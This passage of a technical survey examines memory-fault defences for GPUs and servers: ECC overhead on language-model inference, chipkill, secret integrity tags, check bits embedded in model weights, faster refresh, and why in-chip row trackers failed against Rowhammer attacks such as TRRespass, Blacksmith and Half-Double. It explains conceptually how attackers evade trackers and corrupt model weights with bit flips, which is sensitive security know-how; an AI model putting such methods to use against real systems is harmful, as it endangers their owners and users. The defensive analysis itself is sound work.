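The other figures come from informal tests. The user who started the forum thread compared several tasks on a Quadro P5000, a Pascal workstation card. In the blog post *4090 - ECC ON vs ECC OFF*, Saplin fine-tuned a language model and ran a graphics benchmark on an RTX 4090, a consumer card. The card's memory was running above its standard speed, and the post gives only one result for each setting, so a difference of a percentage point or two means little.

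| Card | Task | Loss with ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| Quadro P5000 | Copying data within GPU memory | 20% |
| Quadro P5000 | Multiplying matrices | 0.5% to 2.4% |
| Quadro P5000 | Copying data to or from the host computer | under 0.1% |
| RTX A6000 | Memory bandwidth | up to 12% |
| RTX A6000 | MLPerf inference | 3% to 10% |
| RTX 4090 | Fine-tuning a language model | 5% |
| RTX 4090 | 3DMark graphics test | 1.6% |

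The P5000 results show that a single percentage for ECC's overhead is misleading, because the slowdown depends on how heavily a task uses GPU memory. Copying within GPU memory keeps the memory constantly busy, so it slows by the full loss of bandwidth. Matrix multiplication reuses each number many times in the processor, which leaves some memory bandwidth unused. Copies to the host run at about 12 GB a second, far below what the GPU's memory can deliver even with ECC on.

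There is little evidence about GDDR7. In the forum thread *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell datacentrum ECC OFF*, one user asks how to disable ECC on this GDDR7 card, and another replies that it is always on and no longer reduces speed or capacity. The second user attributes this to the memory itself, which suggests they mean on-die ECC. Neither gives a measurement, so the thread doesn't establish how system-level ECC affects speed or capacity on these cards.

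### Why generating text should suffer most

A language model first processes the whole prompt and then generates the answer one token at a time. The developer am17an explains in *Optimizing Token Generation in llama.cpp's CUDA Backend* that computation limits the first phase and memory limits the second.

To generate one token for one user, the GPU has to read essentially every weight. An A6000 can read at most 768 GB a second, so the 44 GB of weights in the example take 57 milliseconds, which allows 17.5 tokens a second. With 12% less bandwidth, the same read takes 65 milliseconds and the limit also drops by 12%, to 15.4 tokens a second.

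The arithmetic for that token takes only about 0.3 milliseconds. The GPU does about two operations per weight, or 44 billion in all, and an A6000 can do roughly 155 trillion a second. It can process about 200 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights once. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes at least 0.28 seconds, while reading the weights takes 0.06 seconds with or without ECC. ECC's extra transfers can happen during the arithmetic, so the user shouldn't notice them.

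An operator can get some of the same benefit during generation by serving many conversations at once, because one read of the weights then produces a token for each of them. But ECC reduces the space for the attention cache, which limits the number of conversations. The estimates below assume conversations of 2,000 tokens, a full cache and a 12% loss of bandwidth. In each step, the GPU reads all the weights and the whole cache and produces one token per conversation.

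| Weights | ECC | Conversations that fit | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | off | 19 | 67 ms | 280 |
| 16-bit | on | 10 | 71 ms | 140 |
| 8-bit | off | 75 | 67 ms | 1,120 |
| 8-bit | on | 66 | 71 ms | 930 |

With 16-bit weights, ECC halves the card's output, mostly because it reduces memory capacity. Each step takes only 4 milliseconds longer, so individual users hardly notice, but the card serves about half as many of them. With 8-bit weights, output falls by 17%, because the 3 gibibytes lost to ECC are a much smaller share of the memory left after the weights are loaded. A service that never fills its cache would lose only bandwidth. These figures are upper limits on speed that real software doesn't reach, but they suggest that operators should check free memory before worrying about the published slowdowns.

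Nobody seems to have published a comparison of token generation on a recent GDDR card with ECC on and off. The nearest evidence is from tests of experimental codes for HBM. In *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B generates 139.3 tokens a second when the check bits stay inside the memory chips, and 110.1 and 90.8 with two stronger codes that send check bits over the memory bus. Those codes are more demanding than a GPU's SECDED, so the results don't show how much speed a GDDR card would lose, but they do support the expectation that generation slows down when check bits compete with weights for bandwidth.

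### How common is it to run without ECC?

ECC is off by default on GDDR6 cards, and the two unnamed cloud providers in the GPUBreach study left it off. Lin and colleagues attribute this to ECC slowing the GPU by up to 10% and using 6% of its memory. That is a reasonable guess, but they don't report asking the providers, who may have just kept the default setting.

Customers who rent GPUs can't always change the ECC setting. GPUThor reports that it was locked on the cards rented for the study, while GPUHammer reports that Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers switch ECC off on the GPUs in their virtual machines. The setting applies to the whole card, so people who share a card all get the setting its administrator chooses.

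These are only a few observations, and no survey shows what share of rented GPUs run without ECC. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* also states that some providers leave ECC off by default, but it cites earlier work on GPU Rowhammer for this, so it doesn't add an independent observation.

Running without ECC also hides ordinary faults. In *Impact of enabling ECC on power and performance*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, an operator with many GDDR cards describes one that kept producing wrong results, which were the only sign of a fault. After enabling ECC, the operator quickly found a series of double-bit errors on that card and planned to enable ECC on all the others.

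## Would stronger codes stop multi-bit flips?

ECC on the A6000 failed because hammering put two or three flips into one codeword. A designer could switch to a code that repairs any two flips in a 32-byte block. A standard construction needs 18 check bits, slightly more than a GDDR6 card has room for. But at the flip density Lin and colleagues measured on the A5000, the birthday estimate still gives about eight 32-byte blocks per gigabyte with three flips. Repairing each further flip would need about nine more check bits, and attackers have raised the number of flips much faster than that.

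### Repairing a whole chip

Many servers use chipkill, a kind of code that can rebuild everything a failed memory chip should have returned. *SafeGuard* (Fakhrzadehgan, Patt and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical module with 18 chips, each of which supplies four bits of every 72-bit transfer. Sixteen chips hold data and two hold check data. The code treats the four bits from each chip as a single symbol, and it can find and correct a wrong symbol whether one of its bits has flipped or all four.

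Chipkill works well when a chip breaks. But all the chips on such a module open the corresponding row at once, so hammering disturbs them all. Two flips that fall at random among the 72 bits have only a 4% chance of being on the same chip. In *CSI:Rowhammer*, Juffinger, Lamster and colleagues note that chipkill can't correct flips from different chips, and cite tests in which hammering flipped up to seven bits of one 64-bit word.

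The 18-chip code has only two check chips, too few to repair any one bad chip and also detect every failure of two, although Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues credit it with doing so. Sixteen data chips allow 16¹⁶ codewords, but any 15 chips can hold only 16¹⁵ different patterns, so some pairs of codewords must agree on those 15 chips and differ only on the other three. If an attacker changes two of the three to match the wrong codeword, the controller treats the third chip as the faulty one and changes it to match as well. Kamadan and colleagues got past the ECC of DDR4 servers in this way, with only two flips. A code that repairs one chip and always detects two bad ones needs at least three check chips. Some servers get four by reading two modules together, which makes memory slower to respond.

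GPUs have a more basic problem, because each 32-byte read on a GDDR6 card comes from one chip. If that chip returns bad data, no other chip holds anything to rebuild it from. Keeping a copy on a second chip doesn't solve this, because when the copies disagree the controller can't determine which is right. With three copies, the controller could use the value that two agree on, but only a third of the memory would be usable.

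The GPU could instead spread its codewords over 18 chips, as servers do. Each chip delivers at least 32 bytes at a time, so checking one 32-byte block would require moving at least 576 bytes. Lin and colleagues suggest chipkill as a stronger defence against GPUThor, but warn that it could require a good deal of storage and bandwidth. They leave the design of an efficient GPU version to future research.

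### Replacing check bits with a secret tag

A system can stop an attacker from using corrupted data it can't repair, as long as it detects the corruption. SafeGuard makes room for this detection by regrouping the check bits servers already have. A processor fetches 64 bytes at a time along with 64 check bits, which SECDED uses as eight sets of eight. Correcting a single flip anywhere in the 64 bytes takes only ten bits. SafeGuard uses another eight to recover from a broken pin or column, which leaves 46 for detecting corruption.

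Those 46 bits hold a message authentication code, a tag that the memory controller computes from the data, their address and a secret key. The controller picks the key at random when the machine starts. On every read, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. Attackers can work out ordinary check bits, as Cojocar and colleagues did, because each is the parity of bits in known positions. But without the key, they can't predict which changes would leave the tag valid, however many bits they flip.

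If a tag has *n* bits, a corrupted block passes the comparison with probability 1/2ⁿ. The table assumes, as Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues do, that an attacker corrupts one block every 64 milliseconds without interruption. It counts one comparison per block.

| Tag length | Where it would fit or is in use | Chance that a corrupted block passes | Average time until one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | All the check bits for 32 bytes on a GDDR6 card | 1 in 65,536 | 70 minutes |
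| 28 bits | Intel TDX, which protects virtual machines | 1 in 268 million | 199 days |
| 32 bits | SafeGuard on chipkill modules | 1 in 4.3 billion | 8.7 years |
| 46 bits | SafeGuard on SECDED modules | 1 in 70 trillion | 143,000 years |
| 56 bits | CSI:Rowhammer | 1 in 72,000 trillion | 146 million years |

Repair attempts shorten these times, because each one is another chance for bad data to match the tag. When the tag doesn't match, SafeGuard tries to correct a single bit and then rebuilds each of 64 columns in turn, comparing the tag after every attempt. That makes up to 66 comparisons per block and cuts the 143,000 years to about 2,200. On chipkill modules, SafeGuard stores the tag on one check chip and a parity of the other chips on the second. Trying every chip would cut the 8.7 years to under six months, so the controller rebuilds the chip that failed last time before it compares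 the tag.

Both designs exist only in simulation, although processors with TDX can check such tags. SafeGuard slowed a simulated four-core computer by 0.7% on average and 3.6% at worst. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues tested its reliability against natural faults in a model of 10 million memory modules over seven years. For CSI:Rowhammer, Juffinger and colleagues measured average slowdowns of 0.67% and 0.74% with two block sizes, and 4.24% in the worst case. Their simulator doesn't model Rowhammer, so they inserted the bit flips themselves. Both teams simulated ordinary processors running standard benchmarks, and a GPU reading weights at full speed could behave differently.

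The idea doesn't transfer easily to GDDR6, as the first line of the table shows. A 16-bit tag would use all the check bits. Reserving ten of them for correction would leave a six-bit tag, and one corrupted block in 64 would pass the check. A tag covering 128 bytes would have as many check bits as on a server, but the controller would have to fetch all 128 bytes to verify any 32. Lin and colleagues expect integrity checks like these to stop their exploits, but the card would also have to withhold the data until the check had finished. The A6000 let programs use corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds.

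A tag doesn't prevent outages, because an attacker can still crash programs by repeatedly causing errors that the system can't repair. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider a crash better than letting the attacker take over the machine.

### Repair by trial and error

A tag shows that the data has changed but not which bits. CSI:Rowhammer therefore searches for the original data by flipping bits and recomputing the tag until it matches. Eight parity bits narrow the search, since each covers an eighth of the block and shows whether that part contains an odd number of flips. The memory controller handles single flips. If there are more, it interrupts the program and calls the operating system, which runs the search from a small memory inside the processor that Rowhammer can't reach.

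The table gives the estimated averages for 32-byte blocks. Calling the operating system adds about 0.2 milliseconds to every search for more than one flip.

| Flips in the block | Tags computed | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 11 nanoseconds |
| 2 | 711 | 2.4 microseconds |
| 5 | 69 million | 0.24 seconds |
| 6 | 3.1 billion | 10.5 seconds |
| 7 | 121 billion | 6.9 minutes |
| 8 | 5.7 trillion | 5.4 hours |

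Model weights may not need this search. If the damaged memory holds an unmodified copy of a file, the operating system can reload it from disk, however many bits have flipped. This suits weights, which don't change while a model is answering requests. On a GPU, the driver would have to fetch the clean copy.

Long searches also weaken the tag, by more than its 56 bits suggest. The tag sits in the same memory as the data and can suffer flips itself, so in searches for up to five flips the software accepts a tag with as many as three wrong bits. This raises the chance that a wrong guess passes to about 1 in 2.5 trillion. A search for five flips makes 69 million guesses, so roughly one search in 36,000 would end in a false repair. An attacker who could cause five flips in a block at every attempt would get one after about four hours on average. With double flips it would take about 14 years.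 (The paper gives a much lower risk for double flips, apparently because it counts one comparison per attack and not the hundreds that the search makes.)

That is less worrying than it sounds, because the attacker can't choose what a false repair changes, and the operating system would have handled tens of thousands of errors by then. An operator would still be wise to limit the search to a few flips and reload or stop after that.

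### Check bits inside the weights

The codes described so far treat all data alike. Guan, Ning and colleagues (2019), in *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN*, found that the weights of image classifiers contain enough redundancy to hold their own check bits. An 8-bit weight can range from −128 to 127, but in the nine networks they examined, more than 99% of the weights were between −64 and 63. The top two bits of such a weight are always the same. For example, 5 is 00000101 and −5 is 11111011. The second bit can therefore store a check bit, and the hardware can restore the original value after a read by copying the first bit.

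Eight weights take up 64 bits. If seven of them are small, they provide the seven free bits that SECDED needs for a 64-bit codeword. But large weights can occur anywhere, and decoding requires knowing which weight has no free bit. Guan and colleagues therefore retrain the network so that only every eighth weight may be large. After each training step, they set any other weight that is out of range to −64 or 63. In SqueezeNet, a small network, the first step cut accuracy from 57.0% to 11.5%, but about four passes through the training data brought it back to 57.1%. The other retrained networks also recovered, losing at most 0.01 percentage points.

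The team then used software to inject random flips into three networks. The code protected them about as well as the usual 72-bit SECDED and needed no extra memory. The hardware exists only as a design, which adds some wiring to an ordinary ECC circuit.

We can learn little from these experiments about an attacker who chooses the flips. Like 72-bit SECDED, the code corrects any single flip and detects any double flip, but it does worse with three. All 64 odd combinations of its seven checks correspond to a bit position, so every triple flip causes a miscorrection, compared with slightly more than half of triple flips in a 72-bit codeword.

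A larger gap is that the code covers only the weights. Guan and colleagues store biases as 32-bit integers and leave them unprotected, and Abumandour and colleagues point out that software loads these biases into the same vulnerable memory. In their tests on ResNet18, a random flip in one of the high-precision sets of numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip in the 8-bit weights typically had no effect. Few of the stored bits lie outside the 8-bit weights, so protecting all of those bits with ordinary SECDED would add at most about 1.2% to the model's size in the networks they studied.

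### Protecting only the most sensitive weights

A much stronger code is practical if it covers fewer bits. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, apply this to image classifiers and to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They find the most sensitive layers by injecting flips into one layer at a time or by using gradients, and then protect the top few bits of the weights in those layers. In the language models, each codeword covers the top four bits of 12 weights. It uses 88 check bits for these 48 bits and can repair 12 errors.

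The 88 check bits go into the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, where small changes hardly affect the model. This space fits enough check bits to protect at most 48% of a model. A secret key determines how the check bits are hidden and which weights share a codeword, so an attacker without the key can't deliberately overload one codeword by flipping bits in neighbouring weights.

Rahaman and colleagues tested both random and chosen flips, all injected in software. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal with up to 12% of the bits in the protected layers flipped at random. For chosen flips, they used published attacks that search for the most harmful bits. SilentStriker, for example, cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a general-knowledge test from 70% to 37%, and the code restored it to 70%. The code also corrected an attack with 1.17 million flips on an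 8-billion-parameter model. An attack that flips only sign bits can cause at most 12 errors in a codeword, one per weight, so the code can repair it however many weights it hits. An attacker who knew the code needed 23 times as many errors to do the same damage as on an unprotected model.

All this assumes that the layers holding the check bits stay free of errors. When 12% of the bits flip, a codeword has about six errors among its 48 protected bits, well within the limit of 12. If the check bits flipped at the same rate, the codeword would have about 16 errors in total, and most codewords would fail. Real hammering is unlikely to flip close to 12% of the bits, but an attacker can choose which rows to hammer, and the rows with the check bits are an obvious target. The team has also not built the hardware. It synthesised a circuit that detects flips as weights are loaded, and estimates that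 the circuit would add 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator.

*LEAN* (2026) uses training to reduce the number of weights that a selective code has to cover. Without the code, an attacker who adapted to the defence brought the network down to chance accuracy within 50 flips, and did the same to networks hardened by four earlier methods. For language models, *LM-Fix* (2025) detects flips and restores the damaged weights from a redundant region for each transformer block. These regions take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory.

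Unlike system-level ECC, codes embedded in the weights could reveal that an attacker has overwritten a weight through corrupted page tables, because the check bits hidden in other weights would be unchanged and a later check could find the mismatch. However, an attacker with that much access might also read the key or alter the program that does the checking.

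## Does refreshing memory more often prevent flips?

If the controller refreshes a victim row before activations of the aggressor row reach the Rowhammer threshold, no bits flip and the attacker has to start over. Refreshing more often can therefore prevent errors that ECC would otherwise have to correct.

How fast is fast enough? A bank needs a minimum time between two activations, so an attacker can fit only a limited number into one refresh window. No bit can flip if

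refresh window < threshold × minimum time between activations.

For GDDR6, Lin and colleagues put the minimum time between row activations at about 45 nanoseconds. They found a threshold of 12,300 activations on the A6000, so the refresh window would have to be shorter than 12,300 × 45 nanoseconds, or 0.55 milliseconds. The card sends a refresh command every 1,407 nanoseconds and needs 16,384 commands to cover every row, so its window is 23 milliseconds. It would have to refresh each row about 42 times as often.

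The A6000 already sends about 35% more refresh commands than the GDDR6 standard demands, and its bits flip anyway.

If the attacker alternates between two aggressor rows, the activations of both have to fit into the window. Hu and colleagues needed about 8,500 activations per row, so two rows would take 17,000, which gives a bound of 0.77 milliseconds. The bound also assumes that the attacker closes each row as soon as possible. Holding a row open longer reduces the number of activations needed but makes each one take more time, so a designer would have to find the combination of open time and activation count that flips a bit soonest.

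### Why the memory can't keep up

At 42 times the present rate, refresh commands would arrive every 34 nanoseconds. The chip has to open and close a row to refresh it, which takes at least 45 nanoseconds, so the A6000 couldn't refresh that fast even if it did nothing else.

It wouldn't have to, because the bound leaves out the time that refreshing takes away from the attacker, who can't hammer a bank while it is being refreshed. Between two refreshes of the same row, the bank has to carry out all 16,384 refresh commands. Even at only 45 nanoseconds each, they would take 0.74 milliseconds. If programs then had just under 0.55 milliseconds per window, an attacker couldn't reach the threshold, but the bank would spend 57% of its time on refresh.

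Real refresh commands take longer because each one covers several rows. On this card, each command covers four of the 65,536 rows in each bank. The table assumes 100 nanoseconds per command, which is a guess for the A6000.

| Refresh rate | Window | Share of time spent refreshing | Activations that fit | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 23 ms | 7% | 476,000 | 39 |
| Doubled | 11.5 ms | 14% | 220,000 | 18 |
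| Tripled | 7.7 ms | 21% | 134,000 | 11 |
| 8 times | 2.9 ms | 57% | 28,000 | 2.2 |
| 10.5 times | 2.2 ms | 75% | 12,300 | 1 |

On these figures, the card becomes safe only when it spends three-quarters of its time refreshing. The slowdown could be smaller if the controller refreshes one bank at a time, because programs can still use the other banks. But a program that needs data from the bank being refreshed has to wait.

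The last two columns assume an attacker who puts every activation into a single row. Published attacks use many of their activations on decoys, so a smaller increase in the refresh rate could stop them. Doubling the rate would have cut GPUHammer's roughly 16,000 activations per aggressor row to under 8,000, well below the threshold. Tripling it would still leave GPUThor about 31,000 of its 110,000 activations, or two and a half times the threshold, if the attack slowed down in proportion. GPUThor would probably flip far fewer bits, though, because only the weaker cells would still fail.

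### The threshold depends on what the row held before

Any safe refresh rate depends on the threshold, which varies even between measurements of the same row. Luo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) found in *DejaVu* that the threshold also depends on the data a row held earlier.

They tested 112 DDR4 chips from the three major manufacturers. In each test, they filled a victim row with all zeros or all ones and hammered the rows on either side until a bit flipped. If the row had previously held the opposite data, a flip took about 3% fewer activations on average than if they had written to the row only once, and up to 28.1% fewer in the worst case. Writing the same data twice made the row about 3% harder to disturb.

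A refresh setting has to account for the worst case rather than the average, because an attacker looks for the weakest rows. If the A6000's weakest cell reacted that strongly, the bound would fall from 0.55 to 0.40 milliseconds, but nobody has shown that it does. The tests covered only DDR4, and a threshold measured on a GPU may already include some of the effect, depending on how the researchers filled the rows.

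The cause is uncertain. One possibility is that overwriting a cell with the opposite value doesn't charge or discharge it completely. Luo and colleagues tested this by giving the second write more time to finish. The difference nearly disappeared only when they waited more than 400 times as long as the standard requires, so they think incomplete charging can't be the whole explanation. They also hypothesize that writing changes which defects near the transistor hold trapped charge, and that this affects how fast the cell leaks.

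The data a row had held before also affected ordinary leakage. Without refresh, rows that held zeros before the researchers wrote ones to them lost 10.4% more bits than rows to which they wrote ones twice.

Refresh was off during the hammering tests. A refresh restores the value a cell already holds, much like writing the same data twice, so it might undo part of the weakening. This is only a conjecture, but it would matter for model weights because a program loads them once and leaves them in place through many refreshes.

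Luo and colleagues also estimated how much a safety margin would slow programs. Configuring existing defences, which refresh selected rows or count activations, for a 20% lower threshold slowed programs by 6.3% on average. A system that relied on the general refresh rate would need 25% more refresh commands for the same margin. A 20% margin still wouldn't cover the worst row in the tests.

### From doubling to tripling

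In the first study of Rowhammer, published in 2014, Kim and colleagues reported that the flips stopped when they cut the refresh window from 64 milliseconds to 8.2, refreshing almost eight times as often. Even that window is slightly too long by the bound, which calls for 7.6 milliseconds at their lowest threshold of 139,000 activations. Refresh took up 1.4% to 4.5% of the time of memory modules in use then. Kim and colleagues calculated that this would rise to between 11% and 35%, and thought few systems could accept that much overhead.

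Computer makers' early firmware fixes typically doubled the refresh rate, which cut the time between refreshes to 32 milliseconds. At one activation every 55 nanoseconds, an attacker can activate a row about 580,000 times in that interval, more than four times the lowest number that caused a flip in the 2014 tests. Doubling the rate therefore made attacks harder and protected the sturdier modules, but the weakest ones remained open to attack.

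Vendors still recommend faster refresh as one measure among several. In a 2024 bulletin on the ZenHammer attack, AMD advised customers to use a higher refresh rate than standard, without naming a rate, along with ECC and other protections. It also recommended disabling postponed refresh, which lets a controller hold back several refresh commands while programs are busy and send them later in a burst. A short delay hardly lengthens the refresh window. But the trackers inside memory chips rely on refresh commands for time to refresh victim rows, as Lin and colleagues point out, so a longer gap between commands gives an attacker more time to hammer before a tracker can respond.

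Phoenix is an attack that gets past the trackers in DDR5 modules from SK Hynix. In its developers' tests, tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix from flipping bits but slowed the system by 8.4%, according to SecurityWeek. This is the best measurement of the slowdown on recent memory.

That doesn't make tripled refresh a safe setting for DDR5 in general. The standard window is 32 milliseconds, and a third of that still leaves time for more than 200,000 activations. Only 20,000, divided between two rows, would be enough to flip a bit if DDR5 cells are about as weak as the weakest DDR4 cells that Kim and colleagues tested in 2020. The tripled rate probably worked because Phoenix has to evade the trackers, which may get three times as many chances to act. An attack that evaded them more efficiently might succeed even at the tripled refresh rate.

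### AMD's Mixed Refresh Mode

AMD responded to Phoenix with a different change to refresh. Its bulletin, AMD-SB-7048, is dated 15 September 2025, according to the security flaw database entry *Phoenix* (Vulners, 2025). In the bulletin, AMD confirmed that it had released firmware for Ryzen processors that can turn on a setting called Mixed Refresh Mode to protect against Rowhammer, according to Antipov's *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (2026). The mode is now on by default on boards with recent versions of this firmware, although the details depend on the board's manufacturer.

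DDR5 offers several ways to refresh the same rows. In the normal mode, one command refreshes rows in all the banks, and the memory can do nothing else for a time called tRFC1. In a finer mode, the controller sends twice as many commands, but each covers fewer rows and needs a shorter wait, tRFC2. It can also refresh one bank in each group of banks while the others keep working, with a wait called tRFCsb. Mixed Refresh Mode uses tRFC2 and tRFCsb.

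More refresh commands don't necessarily refresh each row more often. In DDR5's finer mode, commands come twice as often but each refreshes half as many rows, so the window stays the same. If AMD's mode works like this, the bound is no easier to meet. The mode could still help by giving the trackers more frequent chances to act, or by disrupting an attack that depends on the timing of refresh commands. AMD has not given either explanation, and the press reports mention no test of Phoenix against the new mode.

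The effect on speed is just as unclear. Antipov writes in the headline that AMD slowed DDR5 down, but the article gives no measurement. Antipov also warns against applying the 8.4% figure to Mixed Refresh Mode, since tripling the refresh rate is a different mechanism. PC Games Hardware, the magazine whose report the article draws on, didn't measure a slowdown either.

Mujtaba's *ASUS Intros New BIOS For Its AM5 800 & 600-Series Motherboards* reports that ASUS changed the default of a refresh setting from "Normal" to "Relaxed", which appears to be its name for the mixed mode. Mujtaba reproduces informal tuning advice, without figures, that Normal usually works best for games, while Relaxed can slightly improve bandwidth and latency in synthetic tests. Results from games would be a poor guide for a language model running on the processor anyway, because such a model depends heavily on memory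 bandwidth.

Stability is a more definite problem for people who tune their memory by hand. The controller used to ignore the tRFC2 and tRFCsb values, so a user could set them far too low without noticing. Now it enforces them, and values that are too low can cause hardware errors and crashes or stop the computer from starting. Switching back to Normal may restore the old behaviour, but it also removes the added protection.

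### Can the owner of a GPU change the refresh rate?

AMD's change applies to main memory, so it can protect weights that a Ryzen processor uses directly or a copy waiting to be loaded onto a graphics card. It does not protect weights in the card's own memory, which the GPU's controller refreshes.

GPUs seem to have no supported setting for refreshing memory more often. Lin and colleagues, who developed the GPUHammer attack, had to work out the A6000's refresh interval from the timing of their own programs. AMD's bulletin on the attack refers owners of its GDDR6 cards to ECC, as NVIDIA's notices do for theirs.

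A vendor could presumably change the refresh rate through firmware, but a language model generating text for one user would slow down in proportion to the lost memory bandwidth. If each refresh command takes 100 nanoseconds, as assumed above, and all banks wait at once, doubling the A6000's refresh rate would reduce its usable bandwidth by about 8%, and tripling the rate would reduce it by about 15%, compared with up to 12% for ECC. Unlike ECC, faster refresh would take up no memory, but doubling or tripling the rate wouldn't stop GPUThor.

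## Why did the row trackers built into memory chips fail?

Refreshing a whole chip more often wastes nearly all the extra refreshes on rows that nobody is attacking. Manufacturers therefore build trackers into memory chips that look for rows a program opens unusually often and refresh only their neighbours. This defence, called Target Row Refresh (TRR), has probably been common in DDR4 since about 2016.

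TRR stopped the attacks its designers knew about. *TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) reported that the standard methods flipped no bits on 42 recent DDR4 modules, but a modified method flipped bits on 13 of them. Later attacks got past the trackers in other ways or applied earlier methods to new hardware.

### How a tracker works

A tracker has to detect which rows a program is hammering and refresh their neighbours in time. A bank has tens of thousands of rows, and counting the openings of each one takes up expensive space on the chip. Most trackers therefore keep a small table of rows or sample only some recent openings.

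The chip does the extra refreshes during ordinary refresh commands. The controller of a DDR4 module sends one such command every 7.8 microseconds, then waits a fixed time before using the memory again. The chip uses part of that time to refresh a victim row. TRR needs no changes to the controller or software, so it works in any computer, but the chip has time for only a few extra refreshes. In one module that Frigo and colleagues studied closely, the chip refreshed one victim row per command.

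A simplified tracker with four entries shows the weakness. It records the first four different rows opened after each refresh command and ignores any others. At the next command, it refreshes the neighbours of those four rows and clears its entries. In DDR4, a program can open rows about 100 times between refresh commands. If it hammers four rows evenly, the tracker records all four, and each is opened only about 25 times before its neighbours are refreshed.

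Now suppose the program hammers five rows, far apart from one another, and always in the same order.

| Row | Openings between two refresh commands | In the table? | Openings before the tracker refreshes its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | yes | 20 |
| B | 20 | yes | 20 |
| C | 20 | yes | 20 |
| D | 20 | yes | 20 |
| E | 20 | no | no limit |

After 500 refresh commands, the program has opened row E 10,000 times. That takes about 4 milliseconds of the 64-millisecond refresh window. In tests by Kim and colleagues, opening each of the two rows around a victim row 10,000 times was enough to flip a bit in the weakest DDR4 chips.

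Row E stays out of the table only if it comes last every time. If the order varied at random, each row would miss the table one time in five, and the chance of missing it 500 times in a row would be practically zero. An attacker therefore has to synchronise with the refresh commands, and much of the work in later attacks went into doing so.

A larger table would close this gap. Frigo and colleagues calculate that a DDR4 bank can open rows about 1.4 million times in a refresh window, so at most 140 rows can reach 10,000 openings each. A well-designed table with about 140 entries would catch them all. In *BLACKSMITH*, Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues estimated that the trackers in the DDR4 modules they tested follow only 4 to 28 rows, and their method tends to overestimate.

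### More rows than the table can hold

TRRespass disproved the assumption that an attacker hammers only one or two rows at a time. Frigo and colleagues first studied two modules on equipment that let them choose every memory command. One module's tracker had room for four rows, as in the toy example, and hammering a fifth defeated it. The other's seemed to hold six, and its behaviour also depended on the order and addresses of the rows.

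Because the designs differed so much, the team wrote a fuzzer, a program that tries random combinations and keeps the ones that work, without needing any knowledge of the tracker. After running for more than six hours on each of the 42 modules, it had flipped bits on 13 of them (31%), including modules with chips from each of the three major manufacturers. A simpler version flipped bits on 5 of 13 phones. The remaining modules may also be vulnerable, since the fuzzer searched only a small part of each.

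These results contradicted the manufacturers' claims. Every module has a small chip that stores technical data, including the number of activations the module's rows can withstand. This entry was "unlimited" on 40 of the 42 modules, but 11 of those 40 had bit flips. Doubling the refresh rate gives a tracker twice as many chances to act, but at least three modules remained vulnerable even then.

A tracker in the processor's memory controller could have added a second defence. Intel had introduced one for servers, but Frigo and colleagues found it in only one of the seven Intel processors they examined. Jattke (2025) reports in *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations* that more recent Intel processors have a defence of this kind.

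### Sampling at predictable times

In TRRespass, the attacker opened all the chosen rows equally often. This pattern is the easiest case for a tracker that detects frequently opened rows, and about two-thirds of the modules withstood the attack.

Jattke and colleagues found that some trackers sampled row openings only at certain moments between refresh commands, so a row opened many times at other moments could go undetected. Their Blacksmith fuzzer therefore varied how often and when it opened each row. This broke the assumption that a heavily used row will eventually be sampled.

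Blacksmith flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules tested, which the team had bought in 2020. TRRespass flipped bits on only 15 of them. Blacksmith also produced 87 times as many flips on average, but the count varied by module, from 14 flips in 256 megabytes of memory on one to 138,601 on another. An attacker who needs to flip a particular bit of a weight would find the first module much harder to use.

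Sampling doesn't have to fail in this way. Suppose the chip picked one of the last *A* openings at random at each refresh command, and refreshed the neighbours of that row. The probability that a row could be opened *T* times without ever being picked would be at most

e^(−*T*/*A*).

With 100 openings between commands and a threshold of 10,000, that probability is e^(−100), or about 1 in 10⁴³. The calculation assumes that only immediate neighbours need protection and that the chip has time to refresh them at every command. Jattke and colleagues also think random selection could be the basis for a secure tracker, but warn that extra refreshes now add very high overhead in recent chips. Unlike the trackers they defeated, a random tracker doesn't let an attacker learn when it will sample.

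### Victims two rows away

Even a tracker that identifies every aggressor row can refresh the wrong rows. TRR's designers assumed that hammering a row endangers only the rows right next to it. Google's *Introducing Half-Double* (2021) showed that in recent chips, the disturbance can reach a row two places away.

Suppose a program opens row 10 many thousands of times and row 11 only a few dozen times. The tracker detects the repeated openings of row 10 and refreshes rows 9 and 11. It doesn't refresh row 12, because the program rarely opens row 11. But row 12 can still lose enough charge to flip a bit, because the few openings of row 11 pass on the disturbance from row 10.

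The tracker can even help the attacker. A chip has to open a row to refresh it, so each protective refresh of row 11 also disturbs row 12. In *Half-Double*, Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues (2022) used this effect to attack recent Chromebooks whose memory had both ECC and TRR. The attack took less than 45 minutes on average.

There is no figure for the share of modules affected to compare with the 13 of 42 or the 40 of 40. According to TechTarget, Google's original tests covered three DDR4 designs from one unnamed manufacturer. They produced errors on recent generations of chips but not on older ones.

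Google says Half-Double depends on a property of the silicon, unlike TRRespass, which exploits gaps in a particular manufacturer's tracker. A chip could refresh two rows on each side of an aggressor, but that would double the number of protective refreshes. Google also says the effect could conceivably reach further than two rows.

### From Intel to AMD, and from DDR4 to DDR5

Most attacks that got past TRR had run on Intel processors. *ZenHammer* (Jattke, Wipfli and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AMD's Zen processors. The trackers are in the memory modules, so they are no stronger in an AMD computer. But the attacks were harder to run there, because AMD had stopped publishing how its processors map addresses to memory rows, and the existing techniques for synchronising with refresh commands worked badly or not at all.

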